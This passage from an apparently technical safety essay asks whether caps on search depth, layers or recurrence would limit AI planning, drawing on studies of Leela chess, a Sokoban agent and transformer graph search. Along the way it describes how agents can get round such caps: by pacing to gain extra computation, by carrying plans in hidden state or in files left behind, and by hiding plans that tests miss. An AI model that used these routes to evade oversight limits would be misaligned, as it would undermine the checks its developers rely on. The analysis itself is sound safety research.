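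Cruz also looked for signs of search in 609 positions where Leela gave roughly equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the landing square of one line's follow-up often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This could happen because the network weighs the two lines against each other, but it could also happen without any comparison, since the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100% and weakening one of two equally likely moves automatically strengthens the other. The test shows that the network represents more than one line and that each first move depends on its own follow-up, but not that the network compares how good the resulting positions are. Cruz also could not tell whether the behavior was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

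A newer Leela network gives similar evidence. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke its computation into *features*, patterns of activation that often have a readable meaning, such as "this square holds one of my own pawns". They traced which features most affected each of the network's two preferred moves. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. Features for the same move affected one another far more than features for different moves did. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel, on largely separate pathways that meet at the output. In one example, the pathway also included the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

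The chess studies give strong evidence that the network looks ahead and some evidence that it follows several lines at once. There is still only weak evidence that it searches, meaning that it compares those lines by where they lead.

### When the output overrides the look-ahead

The network may compute a good line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose if the forward pass stopped after any given layer. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

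The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and the connection through L12H12 still affected the score of the correct move. But the influence of the late layers changed, and they increasingly favored cautious play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

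To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. The researchers call the overriding tendencies "safety priors", learned habits of protecting one's own king and pieces.

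Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29%. Suppressing a single feature, which detected a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability to 91%.

Because of these overrides, finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. Tests of an agent with its search capped could also miss a dangerous plan that is present in its network but absent from its behavior, and a small change to the network could make the agent act on that plan.

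A little search may be enough for Leela to solve forgotten chess puzzles. In 97% of them, its output for predicting the game's result rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network had chosen. A planner capped at one move that compared those two positions would therefore usually prefer the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full engine with different amounts of search, and it solved forgotten puzzles when given enough. A test at one search setting may thus show little about what the same network can do at another.

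### A Sokoban agent with no planner

Leela's policy network learned from tree search which moves work, so its look-ahead could depend on having an explicit planner during training. A Sokoban agent allows a cleaner test because developers can both train and run it without a planner.

In Sokoban, an agent on a small grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the usual training setup, the agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent sees the whole board, so the hard part is working out the consequences of each push.

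*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a Sokoban agent called DRC. Its training was *model-free*, meaning that it received neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure, and learned only by acting, receiving rewards and adjusting its weights. DRC nevertheless competed with systems that used explicit planners. It also handled levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This looked like planning, but complicated heuristics might have produced the same behavior.

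The best-studied version is DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs all of them three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence per step. The network has a *hidden state*, a memory that it carries from one step to the next. In each layer, the hidden state consists of 32 grids called *channels*, each with a number for every square of the board. Small filters called *kernels* update each square from the squares around it, so information mostly spreads one square at a time. Inspectors who checked this agent for explicit planning would find a search depth of zero.

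Bush and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state of one such agent. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, so the agent appeared to hold a plan for the whole level.

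The routes also changed over time in ways that suggested the agent was evaluating them. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, resembling an algorithm called *bidirectional search*. Sometimes a short route ran into an obstacle, and a longer one that worked replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions grew more accurate with each run through the layers, so the plan was improving before the agent had moved.

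To test whether the plan controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the hidden state to mark squares on the short route as never used and to add an arrow pointing along the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of the levels and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most about 30% of the levels. Each edit changed where the agent went many steps later, which is strong evidence of a plan.

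### The planning algorithm, step by step

The evidence for search was weaker at first. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from similar probes that DRC(3,3) certainly represents a plan and acts on it. But the probes gave very little evidence of search, because the researchers never saw two plans represented at the same time, or any value that might decide between them.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that they could read the plan without probes. A *path channel* stands for a direction, such as right. A high number on a square then means that the agent will push a box right from that square, or will itself move right from it. There are 59 path channels, including those that combine several directions. Some predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others cover roughly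 10 to 50 steps. The longer-range channels are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, because they store the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds its plan:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets, which creates short pieces of path at both ends of a possible route.
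2. *Extension kernels* lengthen these pieces, one square at a time. If "right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, while another extends paths backward from the target. Weaker kernels handle turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these numbers back along the path, which erases its last few steps and allows another path to grow.
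4. Where paths in different directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest wins.
5. A few separate channels pick out the next action at the agent's position and pass it to the output.

The extension kernels describe how a push changes a box's position, so they amount to part of a model of the game, which the agent learned for itself.

In one test level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. It turned at a wall and hit another one. Negative numbers spread back from the dead end until the path from the junction faded. The network then extended a path in the other direction, which met the one growing from the box and solved the level. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the dead end to stay positive, the network kept its first path and tried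 to plan straight through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this intervention prevented the erasing in 85% of cases in the longer-range channels and 49% in the shorter-range ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

To test how much the agent relies on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory of earlier steps, so the channels could still respond to the current board but could not carry a plan forward. The share of medium-difficulty levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a fall of 41.3%.

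They also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing particular channels, and counted how often this worked:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next action on the board | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent together | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
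| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The channels just before the output almost directly set the next action, so their high scores are unsurprising. The 86.3% for the box channels is better evidence of planning, because those channels represent where boxes will go later. The channels for the agent's own path score lower, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

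The main analysis covers one trained network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more from different random starting points and labeled their channels automatically. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition between directions. In the original network, that pattern was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, or less than 1%. Planning therefore appeared early in training, with no encouragement beyond the network's design and the rewards.

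Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation a search must include. The network grows several paths, abandons those that fail and selects among those that remain, but it doesn't seem to calculate how good each complete path is. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a partly built path of length 13 and another of length 7, each two squares short of its target, and it chose the longer one. It normally prefers short paths because they connect first. The network searches for a route that works but shows little sign of comparing the outcomes of different routes. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, which is a stronger claim because it also concerns the network's objective.

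The explanation also leaves 21 channels unlabeled and does not account for how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent one square, sometimes change which plan the agent chooses.

### Unfamiliar levels

The Sokoban agent's learned planning partly carried over to unfamiliar situations, where a defender of depth caps might hope it would fail as stored estimates do. The part of DRC(3,3) that chooses the action accepts only 10 by 10 boards, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that works at any size. Although the network had trained only on small boards with four boxes, the modified agent solved 59 of 480 levels (12%) that were larger in both dimensions, many of them with more boxes. Some of its failures on large boards had causes other than size, since it solved just 37% of the levels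 that were no larger than its training boards, and the replacement rule matched the original choice of action only 83% of the time.

Later work found that the network failed on large boards partly because the numbers in its path channels fade as a path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, while the edited one solved them up to 25 by 25. The algorithm already supported longer plans and needed only a small change to the weights to produce them. Stronger changes sometimes made the plans chaotic.

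### Pacing to gain time

The agent's planning can also continue across several steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues made DRC(3,3) wait for six steps at the start of each level, which adds 54 sequential layers of computation, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. Their later paper gives the same figure for showing the network the first position ten times. The extra time helped most in levels with long solutions and in those where the agent would otherwise push a box onto a target too early. The modified agent needed 128 waiting steps to solve one difficult level that was larger than any in training.

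The agent also gained planning time on its own. It sometimes walked in a small loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still forming and a wrong push can do the most damage. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early loops disappeared.

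Replacing each loop with an equal number of waiting steps left the agent's later moves unchanged for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. This suggests that the loops gave the agent time to compute. A comparison network without memory almost never walked in loops. It would gain nothing from waiting, since it cannot carry a plan from one step to the next. A probe could barely detect from the hidden state whether the agent was in a loop, so the agent's network probably learned the habit without representing it as a strategy.

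Limiting computation per move would not prevent DRC(3,3) from getting more computation by taking extra steps before it does anything irreversible. It already does the same amount of computation on every step, so measuring a single step would reveal nothing unusual. A small penalty for each step did not eliminate this behavior, because avoiding one bad push can be worth 10 points.

Reducing the computation within each step can also spread planning over more steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to compare two trained Sokoban agents, one with two layers and one with four, that use roughly the same total computation per step. Both run their layers only once per step but keep a memory between steps. At first the four-layer agent had the more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and ended up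 performing almost equally well. This is consistent with an agent keeping an unfinished plan in memory and continuing it on the next step. That works in Sokoban because the agent can usually make some harmless moves first. An agent that had to make an irreversible choice immediately would not have time to finish its plan this way.

### The missing test of a depth cap

The Sokoban results support the fourth step of the argument as a claim about what is possible, since training produced an agent that forms plans dozens of steps long without an explicit planner. The results do not show how common this is. Sokoban and chess have fixed rules, visible boards and clear goals, and the DRC network's grids match the layout of the game. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a differently designed Sokoban network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether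 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

None of these studies capped an explicit planner as a safety measure and then tested how far ahead the agent still planned. The Sokoban agents have no external planner to cap, and the look-ahead studies of Leela removed its search completely. Sandmann and colleagues came closest by varying Leela's search budget. But that budget limits how many positions the search examines, and those positions can lie along one long line or many short ones. They also measured whether the engine solved puzzles, not whether a tight limit reduced how far ahead it planned.

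A direct test could use Leela's network and vary only the depth cap. It would need positions where an immediate gain leads to a loss well beyond the cap, so that the agent's choice would show whether it accounts for consequences past the cap. Researchers could then disable the attention connections that carry look-ahead and repeat the test. If the agent took the gain more often, internal look-ahead had been making up for the missing search. If it still declined the gain, stored estimates would be the more likely explanation, although other connections might carry look-ahead too.

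Training with the cap in place could also affect how much a network learns to plan. A network trained with a shallow planner may gain more reward from learning to plan internally than one trained with a deep planner. The Sokoban agent trained with no explicit planner and learned to plan, so a tight cap during training could encourage the kind of planning it is supposed to prevent. Testing this would require training agents with different caps and comparing the planning inside their networks.

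## Limiting layers and how far a network can plan in one pass

The chess and Sokoban networks planned inside their own layers, so a cap on search depth would not apply to that planning. A cap on the number of layers would, because layers run one after another. Developers choose the number of layers when they design a network, and an inspector can check it as easily as a search depth. Whether this cap would work better depends on how much planning fits into a given number of layers.

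### Steps that must happen in order

Many helpers working side by side can speed up some calculations but not others. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but enough helpers can finish in ten rounds. The first round adds the numbers in pairs and leaves 512 sums, the second leaves 256, and so on.

*Circuit depth* measures how many sequential steps a calculation needs. A circuit breaks the calculation into simple operations, called gates, and connects each gate to the ones that use its result. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The circuit depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it.

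Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) apply this measure to neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They prefer it to counting layers because it is unclear what counts as a layer, and some kinds of layer do more work in sequence than others. In their version, a gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two numbers, or apply a simple function to one number.

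Their worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output also adds its weighted inputs but keeps a negative total.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
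| Second layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The additions take two rounds because they reduce four numbers to two and then to one. In total, the network performs 47 operations in nine rounds. Widening a network adds mostly parallel work. If both layers had eight units instead of four, the network would perform 159 operations, but its depth would rise only from nine rounds to 11.

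Transformers have the same imbalance on a much larger scale. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, and its attention heads can collect information from thousands of positions within one layer. But each forward pass goes through the layers only once.

Limiting layers restricts what a transformer can compute. One example is deciding whether any route connects two points in a *graph*, which is a set of points joined by links. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, under standard conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for graphs of every size. Compensating with extra width would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the input requires a constant number of extra layers.

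### Opaque serial depth

Each forward pass of a language model can use the tokens that earlier passes produced, so the model can do far more serial work over a long answer than in a single pass. However, part of that work has to go through text that people can read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the remaining, unreadable part *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of dependent steps a model can carry out without passing through a readable intermediate. To calculate it, they mark certain points in the computation as readable, such as the output tokens. They treat each one as a function of the readable points that feed into it, and take the largest circuit depth among these functions. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass over the longest text the model accepts.

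The definition allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without this limit, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could make a very deep computation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that does the same job gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google:

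| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Steps added when the text doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The gap can be even wider. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a looser bound in a few seconds, typically about 28% above the hand calculation. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. This model had 91 billion parameters and 28 layers. The same program gave 5,728 for the smallest Gemma model. The mixture-of-experts calculation assumed a much shorter text, but text length has little effect on these totals. A model can therefore have about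 90 times as much room for stored knowledge as another but less room for serial reasoning.

Each unit of depth in these numbers is a single addition or multiplication, not a planning step, and a network may need hundreds of them to work out the consequences of one action. The bound also covers all the computation the architecture allows, though a trained network may use only a small part of it. Finally, the bound depends on a judgement that the tokens are readable, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no precise test.

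Opaque serial depth covers only the computation done when the model runs. It leaves out any searches whose results training has stored in the weights, which is the larger gap when the measure is used as a safety limit.

### Planning problems that resist parallel work

The strongest theoretical case for a layer cap comes from the study of *Markov decision processes*, the standard mathematical model of planning under chance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy for such a process is *P-complete*. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to speed up with parallel work. If shallow circuits of moderate size could solve one of them, they could solve every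 problem in P, which most theorists believe is impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

That inference needs care, because the theorem is about the worst case. It implies that some decision processes are hard to solve in parallel, but the ones an agent meets may be much easier. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes how the required depth grows as problems get larger, but not how much depth a problem of a particular size requires. A network with 60 layers might have enough depth for every planning problem that matters in practice.

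The theorem also assumes a solver that receives a new decision process as input each time. An agent that works in one environment can do much of the solving during training and reuse the results.

Training probably can't amortize every planning problem exactly. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied agents that cannot observe the full state, and showed that most likely no agent can act optimally on these problems with a practical amount of time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation in advance. This is again a worst-case result, and it concerns perfect play. An agent that falls somewhat short of the optimum could still carry out a harmful long-term plan.

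Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that parallel algorithms can solve the same problems very fast when every action has only one possible outcome. A planner can then work out the best short routes between all pairs of states at once and join them into longer routes. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can choose only the odds of ending up in each state, and there are too many plans with different odds to tabulate. In Sokoban and route-finding, each action has one outcome. For problems like these, there is little reason to expect that every step of a plan uses up a layer.

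### Eight steps in three merges

A network is given nine points in a row, A to I, each linked to the next, and has to work out whether I is reachable from A. It could follow the eight links one at a time, which would take about eight layers if each link took one layer.

*Path merging* is much faster. Every point has a list of the points it can reach, which at first contains only its direct neighbor. In each round, every point picks the farthest point on its list and adds that point's list to its own.

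| Round | List that A adds | Farthest point A can now reach | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | B | 1 |
| Merge 1 | B's list, which reaches C | C | 2 |
| Merge 2 | C's list, which now reaches E | E | 4 |
| Merge 3 | E's list, which now reaches I | I | 8 |

Three merges cover eight steps, and ten would cover 1,024. The method works because all the points extend their lists at the same time. When A adds E's list in the third round, E has already covered the four steps to I. The network does more total work than it would by following one path, but it does that work in parallel, and transformers have plenty of capacity for parallel work.

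Attention is well suited to this. The Sokoban network's filters extended each path by only one square at a time, but an attention head can copy information between any two positions in the text. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives this as the reason transformers need only a logarithmic number of layers to determine whether a graph is connected. Networks that pass messages only along the graph's links need a number of layers that grows polynomially.

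Merrill and Sabharwal estimated that a transformer with 32 layers, as in some small language models, is deep enough to solve the connectivity problem for graphs of roughly a hundred points, and that one with 80 layers is deep enough for graphs of more than a billion. The graph size grows this quickly because their construction needs only about two extra layers each time the graph doubles in size.

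Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, obtained a similar result for look-ahead during a search, with computer-checked proofs. They studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then goes back to try another. Before each move, the network checks which of the next points can reach the goal within L steps, counting the move itself. For every k of at least 3, they constructed a transformer with k layers that achieves

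L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

Five layers give a look-ahead of 5 steps, eight layers give 33, and twelve give 513. The check gives only a yes or no for each branch. It does not find the shortest route or guarantee that the whole search finishes sooner. Graphs with more points also require a wider network.

These constructions make it hard to choose a useful cap on layers. Six layers are enough for nine steps of look-ahead in Ma and Sojoudi's setting, so a cap that ruled out nine steps could allow at most five. The version of Leela's policy network that looked several moves ahead has 15 layers. A developer who capped networks at five layers would give up most of what makes large networks useful. With a higher cap, safety would depend on whether training produces weights that use the available depth.

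### What training finds

Transformers do learn path merging under some training conditions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs whose links all run one way and never form a loop. The network received the links in random order, along with a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route to the goal. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many steps ahead the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

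The results depended heavily on the training examples. In graphs built by adding links at random, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A six-layer network trained on such graphs did poorly on problems that needed five steps. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common and simple shortcuts did not help. After training on this set, the same kind of six-layer network solved problems at all of these distances almost perfectly in one forward pass.

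To see how, Saparov and colleagues changed the network's attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. From this they reconstructed the operations behind each answer. Path merging explained almost all the examples they analyzed, and they found none in an untrained network using the same method. The trained network did not always double its reach at each layer, probably because the task required fewer than six layers. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

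The method became much harder to learn as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on increasingly large graphs, with 14 random initializations for each size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of 31 points, networks with many more parameters reached a mediocre solution sooner but were no more reliable at finding the correct one. A few dozen layers would give Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions ample depth for graphs of this size, so the limit here came from training. All of these networks were tiny compared with language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better.

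### The depth ceiling

Saparov and colleagues' training set contained both short and long problems, so the network could learn a single step first and then repeat it. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked whether a network can discover a planning strategy when its training problems are all the same length and it is scored only on its final answer.

They used *star graphs*, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. The network receives the links in random order, with random numbers as names for the points. It is told which point is the center and which is the target at the tip of one branch, and it has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look the same near the center, so the network does no better than a random guess unless it connects every link between the target and the center.

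Xu and colleagues started each network on paths of three steps and lengthened the paths each time it succeeded, restarting from the original weights for each new length. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A network passed a given length if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

| Model | Training | Longest path solved |
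|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (8 layers, 1.6 million parameters) | From scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

All of the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Most failures were abrupt. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on five-step paths at four of the five branch counts, but no better than guessing on six-step paths at any branch count. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step paths only in graphs with four or five branches. GPT-5.4's accuracy declined more gradually as the paths got longer, and at eight steps it no longer beat guessing.

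Larger models improved more in breadth than in depth. Neither the small transformer nor Qwen 2.5-7B got past three steps, but Qwen perfectly solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which the small transformer could not handle. Graph size does not explain the failures, because GPT-4o also solved those graphs, which have 31 points, but failed on a graph with two branches of six steps, which has only 13.

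Xu and colleagues gave the small transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of eight, but it still solved three-step paths and failed at four. The number of layers was not limiting how far it could plan, so capping the 32-layer version at 16 layers would have made no difference.

The exact ceilings are less certain than the pattern. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but in the other models fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt, so seven steps is probably a lower bound for what GPT-5.4 could learn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples for each type of graph, and the 32-billion-parameter models on 2,000. They argue that more data alone is unlikely to raise the ceiling much, because performance drops sharply from one length to the next and extra data did not help the open-weight models. Newer models may also plan further than GPT-5.4, as GPT-5.4 planned further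 than GPT-4o.

### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

After training only on five-step paths, the best of the fine-tuned models beat guessing on paths of up to eight steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing. The models had the capacity to use the strategy at those lengths, but training on the final answer gave them too little guidance to learn it from the longer paths.

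Their mistakes on longer paths fit this explanation. A fine-tuned model often named a point on the correct branch but not the first one, which accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped before reaching the center.

Most of the difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues taught the strategy explicitly, by training the open-weight language models to write down each point on the way back from the target. After about 20 training updates, the models solved 20-step paths, the longest in the experiment. Written steps provide extra serial computation, so this result alone does not show how far a model can plan in one pass.

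In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write the whole path, then removed the written steps one at a time during training, so that it had to work out more of the path internally. In graphs with two branches, it learned to solve six-step paths without writing anything, twice the length it had learned on its own. With more branches, it still got no further than three steps. Eight layers were therefore enough to plan at least six steps in the simplest graphs.

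Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network had fewer layers than Xu and colleagues' small transformer but planned much further, covering 20 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Saparov and colleagues' mix of short and long problems. That is plausible, but Saparov and colleagues also used hundreds of millions of training examples, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer. In addition, their network let every token collect information from the whole input, whereas each token in the small transformer could use only the tokens before it.

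The two networks also seem to have learned different methods. In Xu and colleagues' small transformer, early layers attended to the target and later ones followed the links back toward the center. This looks like tracing one path in sequence, which uses up layers much faster than path merging. A layer cap would therefore limit sequential tracing much more than path merging, and an inspector could not tell from the number of layers alone which method a network had learned.

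Ordinary training data contain problems of many lengths, so they resemble Saparov and colleagues' mix more than Xu and colleagues' single length. That alone would suggest that large language models could learn to plan many steps ahead in one pass, but GPT-5.4, which presumably also had varied training data, managed only seven steps on this task. Xu and colleagues conclude that, for the models tested so far, long plans in unfamiliar problems probably have to appear in written reasoning, where people can monitor them. A layer cap would not guarantee this protection, because it depends on what current training happens to produce, and different training examples could remove it even if the number of layers stayed the same.

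### What a layer cap leaves free

A layer cap bounds the number of serial steps in one forward pass, including planning steps inside the network, but it does not bound the agent's horizon, because a step has no fixed length in time. A step in a star graph covers one link, while a step such as "get administrator access" could stand for hours of activity if the agent has learned what usually follows from it. Five such steps could form a plan lasting weeks, and stored value estimates can reach further still without using any steps.

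The cap also does little to limit how strongly a network selects among options. Suppose a network scores 1,024 options in parallel and then compares them in pairs, keeping the better one each time. It finds the highest-scoring option after ten rounds. If the options were random draws, this amounts to about 10 bits of optimization by the measure introduced earlier. Each further round lets the network compare twice as many options, which adds one more bit. The main requirement is width, since the network must score all the options at once. Trained networks already do some of their work this way. The newer Leela network assessed candidate moves on largely separate pathways, and the larger language models in Xu and colleagues' tests handled additional branches more easily than longer ones.

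The cap applies to each pass separately, so its effect also depends on what information carries over from one pass to the next. Ma and Sojoudi showed that a network needs few layers to search a graph if it can record where it has been. They constructed a two-layer transformer that outputs one node at a time and takes the record of its earlier moves as input. The first layer links each node in the record to the one before it. In the second layer, one attention head finds unvisited neighbors, and another finds the way back when there are none. The network can complete a depth-first search of any graph up to the size it was built for, however many moves that takes.

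A network capped at one layer would have to be much larger to do this search. Ma and Sojoudi proved that in graphs with many links, a one-layer transformer's size must grow with the square of the number of points, where size is the number of attention heads times width times numerical precision. With two layers, the size grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

They also showed that training can produce the two-layer search. If the first layer is fixed in advance and the training examples are carefully designed, gradient-based training provably learns a method that works on graphs the network has never seen. They tested this on more than 64,000 positions from 300 random 16-point graphs, and the trained network eventually chose a valid move in all of them.

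Networks have more trouble learning the same task through ordinary training. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to continue a written depth-first search. The networks learned to do so, but learning got harder as the graphs grew, and using larger networks didn't make it easier. These difficulties might protect against long searches in practice, but like the depth ceiling, they come from training and not from the number of layers.

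Text is only one way to carry information from one pass to the next. A network can also keep a hidden state, as the Sokoban agent did when it extended a plan over several moves. Even without memory, an agent can change its surroundings and observe the result, for example by leaving a file where it will find it later. Each pass then only has to work out the next move from the current situation.

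## Limiting recurrence and hidden-state loops

A cap on layers limits serial computation only if each layer runs once per forward pass. Some networks run the same layers several times on a hidden state before producing an output. Researchers call this *recurrent depth* and call a transformer that does it a *looped transformer*.

Suppose a network has four layers and runs layers 2 and 3 three times. The hidden state goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which is eight sequential steps, even though the network has only four layers. Ten loops would give 22 steps with the same weights, so a useful cap has to limit how many times layers run, not how many layers the network stores.

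### Loops within a token and across tokens

The effect of a loop depends on how long its hidden state lasts. In the mildest case, the loop ends when the model writes a token, and the next pass starts at the bottom layer. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of steps that does not pass through readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that running a whole network k times per token multiplies this depth by k.

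A recurrent block instead passes a hidden state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues traced the longest unread path through such a network. Each step of the path moves up one layer or along to the next token, so with L layers and T tokens it has at most L + T steps, growing linearly with the text. If the network feeds its top-layer output back into its bottom layer at every token, the path can pass through all the layers at each token, and its length grows with L × T.

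A model could also save hidden states, reload them in a later session, process them further and save the results. A saved state might then contain the work of any number of earlier sessions, so the size of the network and the length of the text would no longer limit how much work it contains. Memory stored as readable text would not have this effect.

The table compares these designs for a network with 60 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens. It leaves out factors that grow only with the logarithm of the network's width or the text's length.

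| Design | Growth of the longest unread path | Steps in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L | 60 |
| Whole network run twice per token | 2 × L | 120 |
| Recurrent blocks across tokens | L + T | 10,060 |
| Top-layer state fed back at every token | L × T | 600,000 |
| Unreadable memory across sessions | no bound from L or T | no limit |

Some recurrent designs are shallower than they look. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has a recurrent hidden state, but a program can compute the state's updates for all tokens in parallel, much as a group of helpers can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by summing pairs. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only a moderate increase in depth.

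A small design change can lengthen the unread path without adding loops. Transformers store intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can use them. In a looped transformer, each loop normally reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. If all the loops share one store, the first loop for a new token can read what the last loop produced for the previous token. The unread path then grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

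### How loops can stand in for search

The effect of an extra loop can be calculated if the loop is a *contraction*, meaning that running it on any two hidden states leaves them at most a fraction q of their original distance apart, where q is less than 1. Repeating the loop then leads to a single final state, and stopping after k loops leaves an error of at most qᵏ times the initial error. With q = 0.5, ten loops reduce the error about a thousandfold, while with q = 0.9 the same reduction takes 66 loops.

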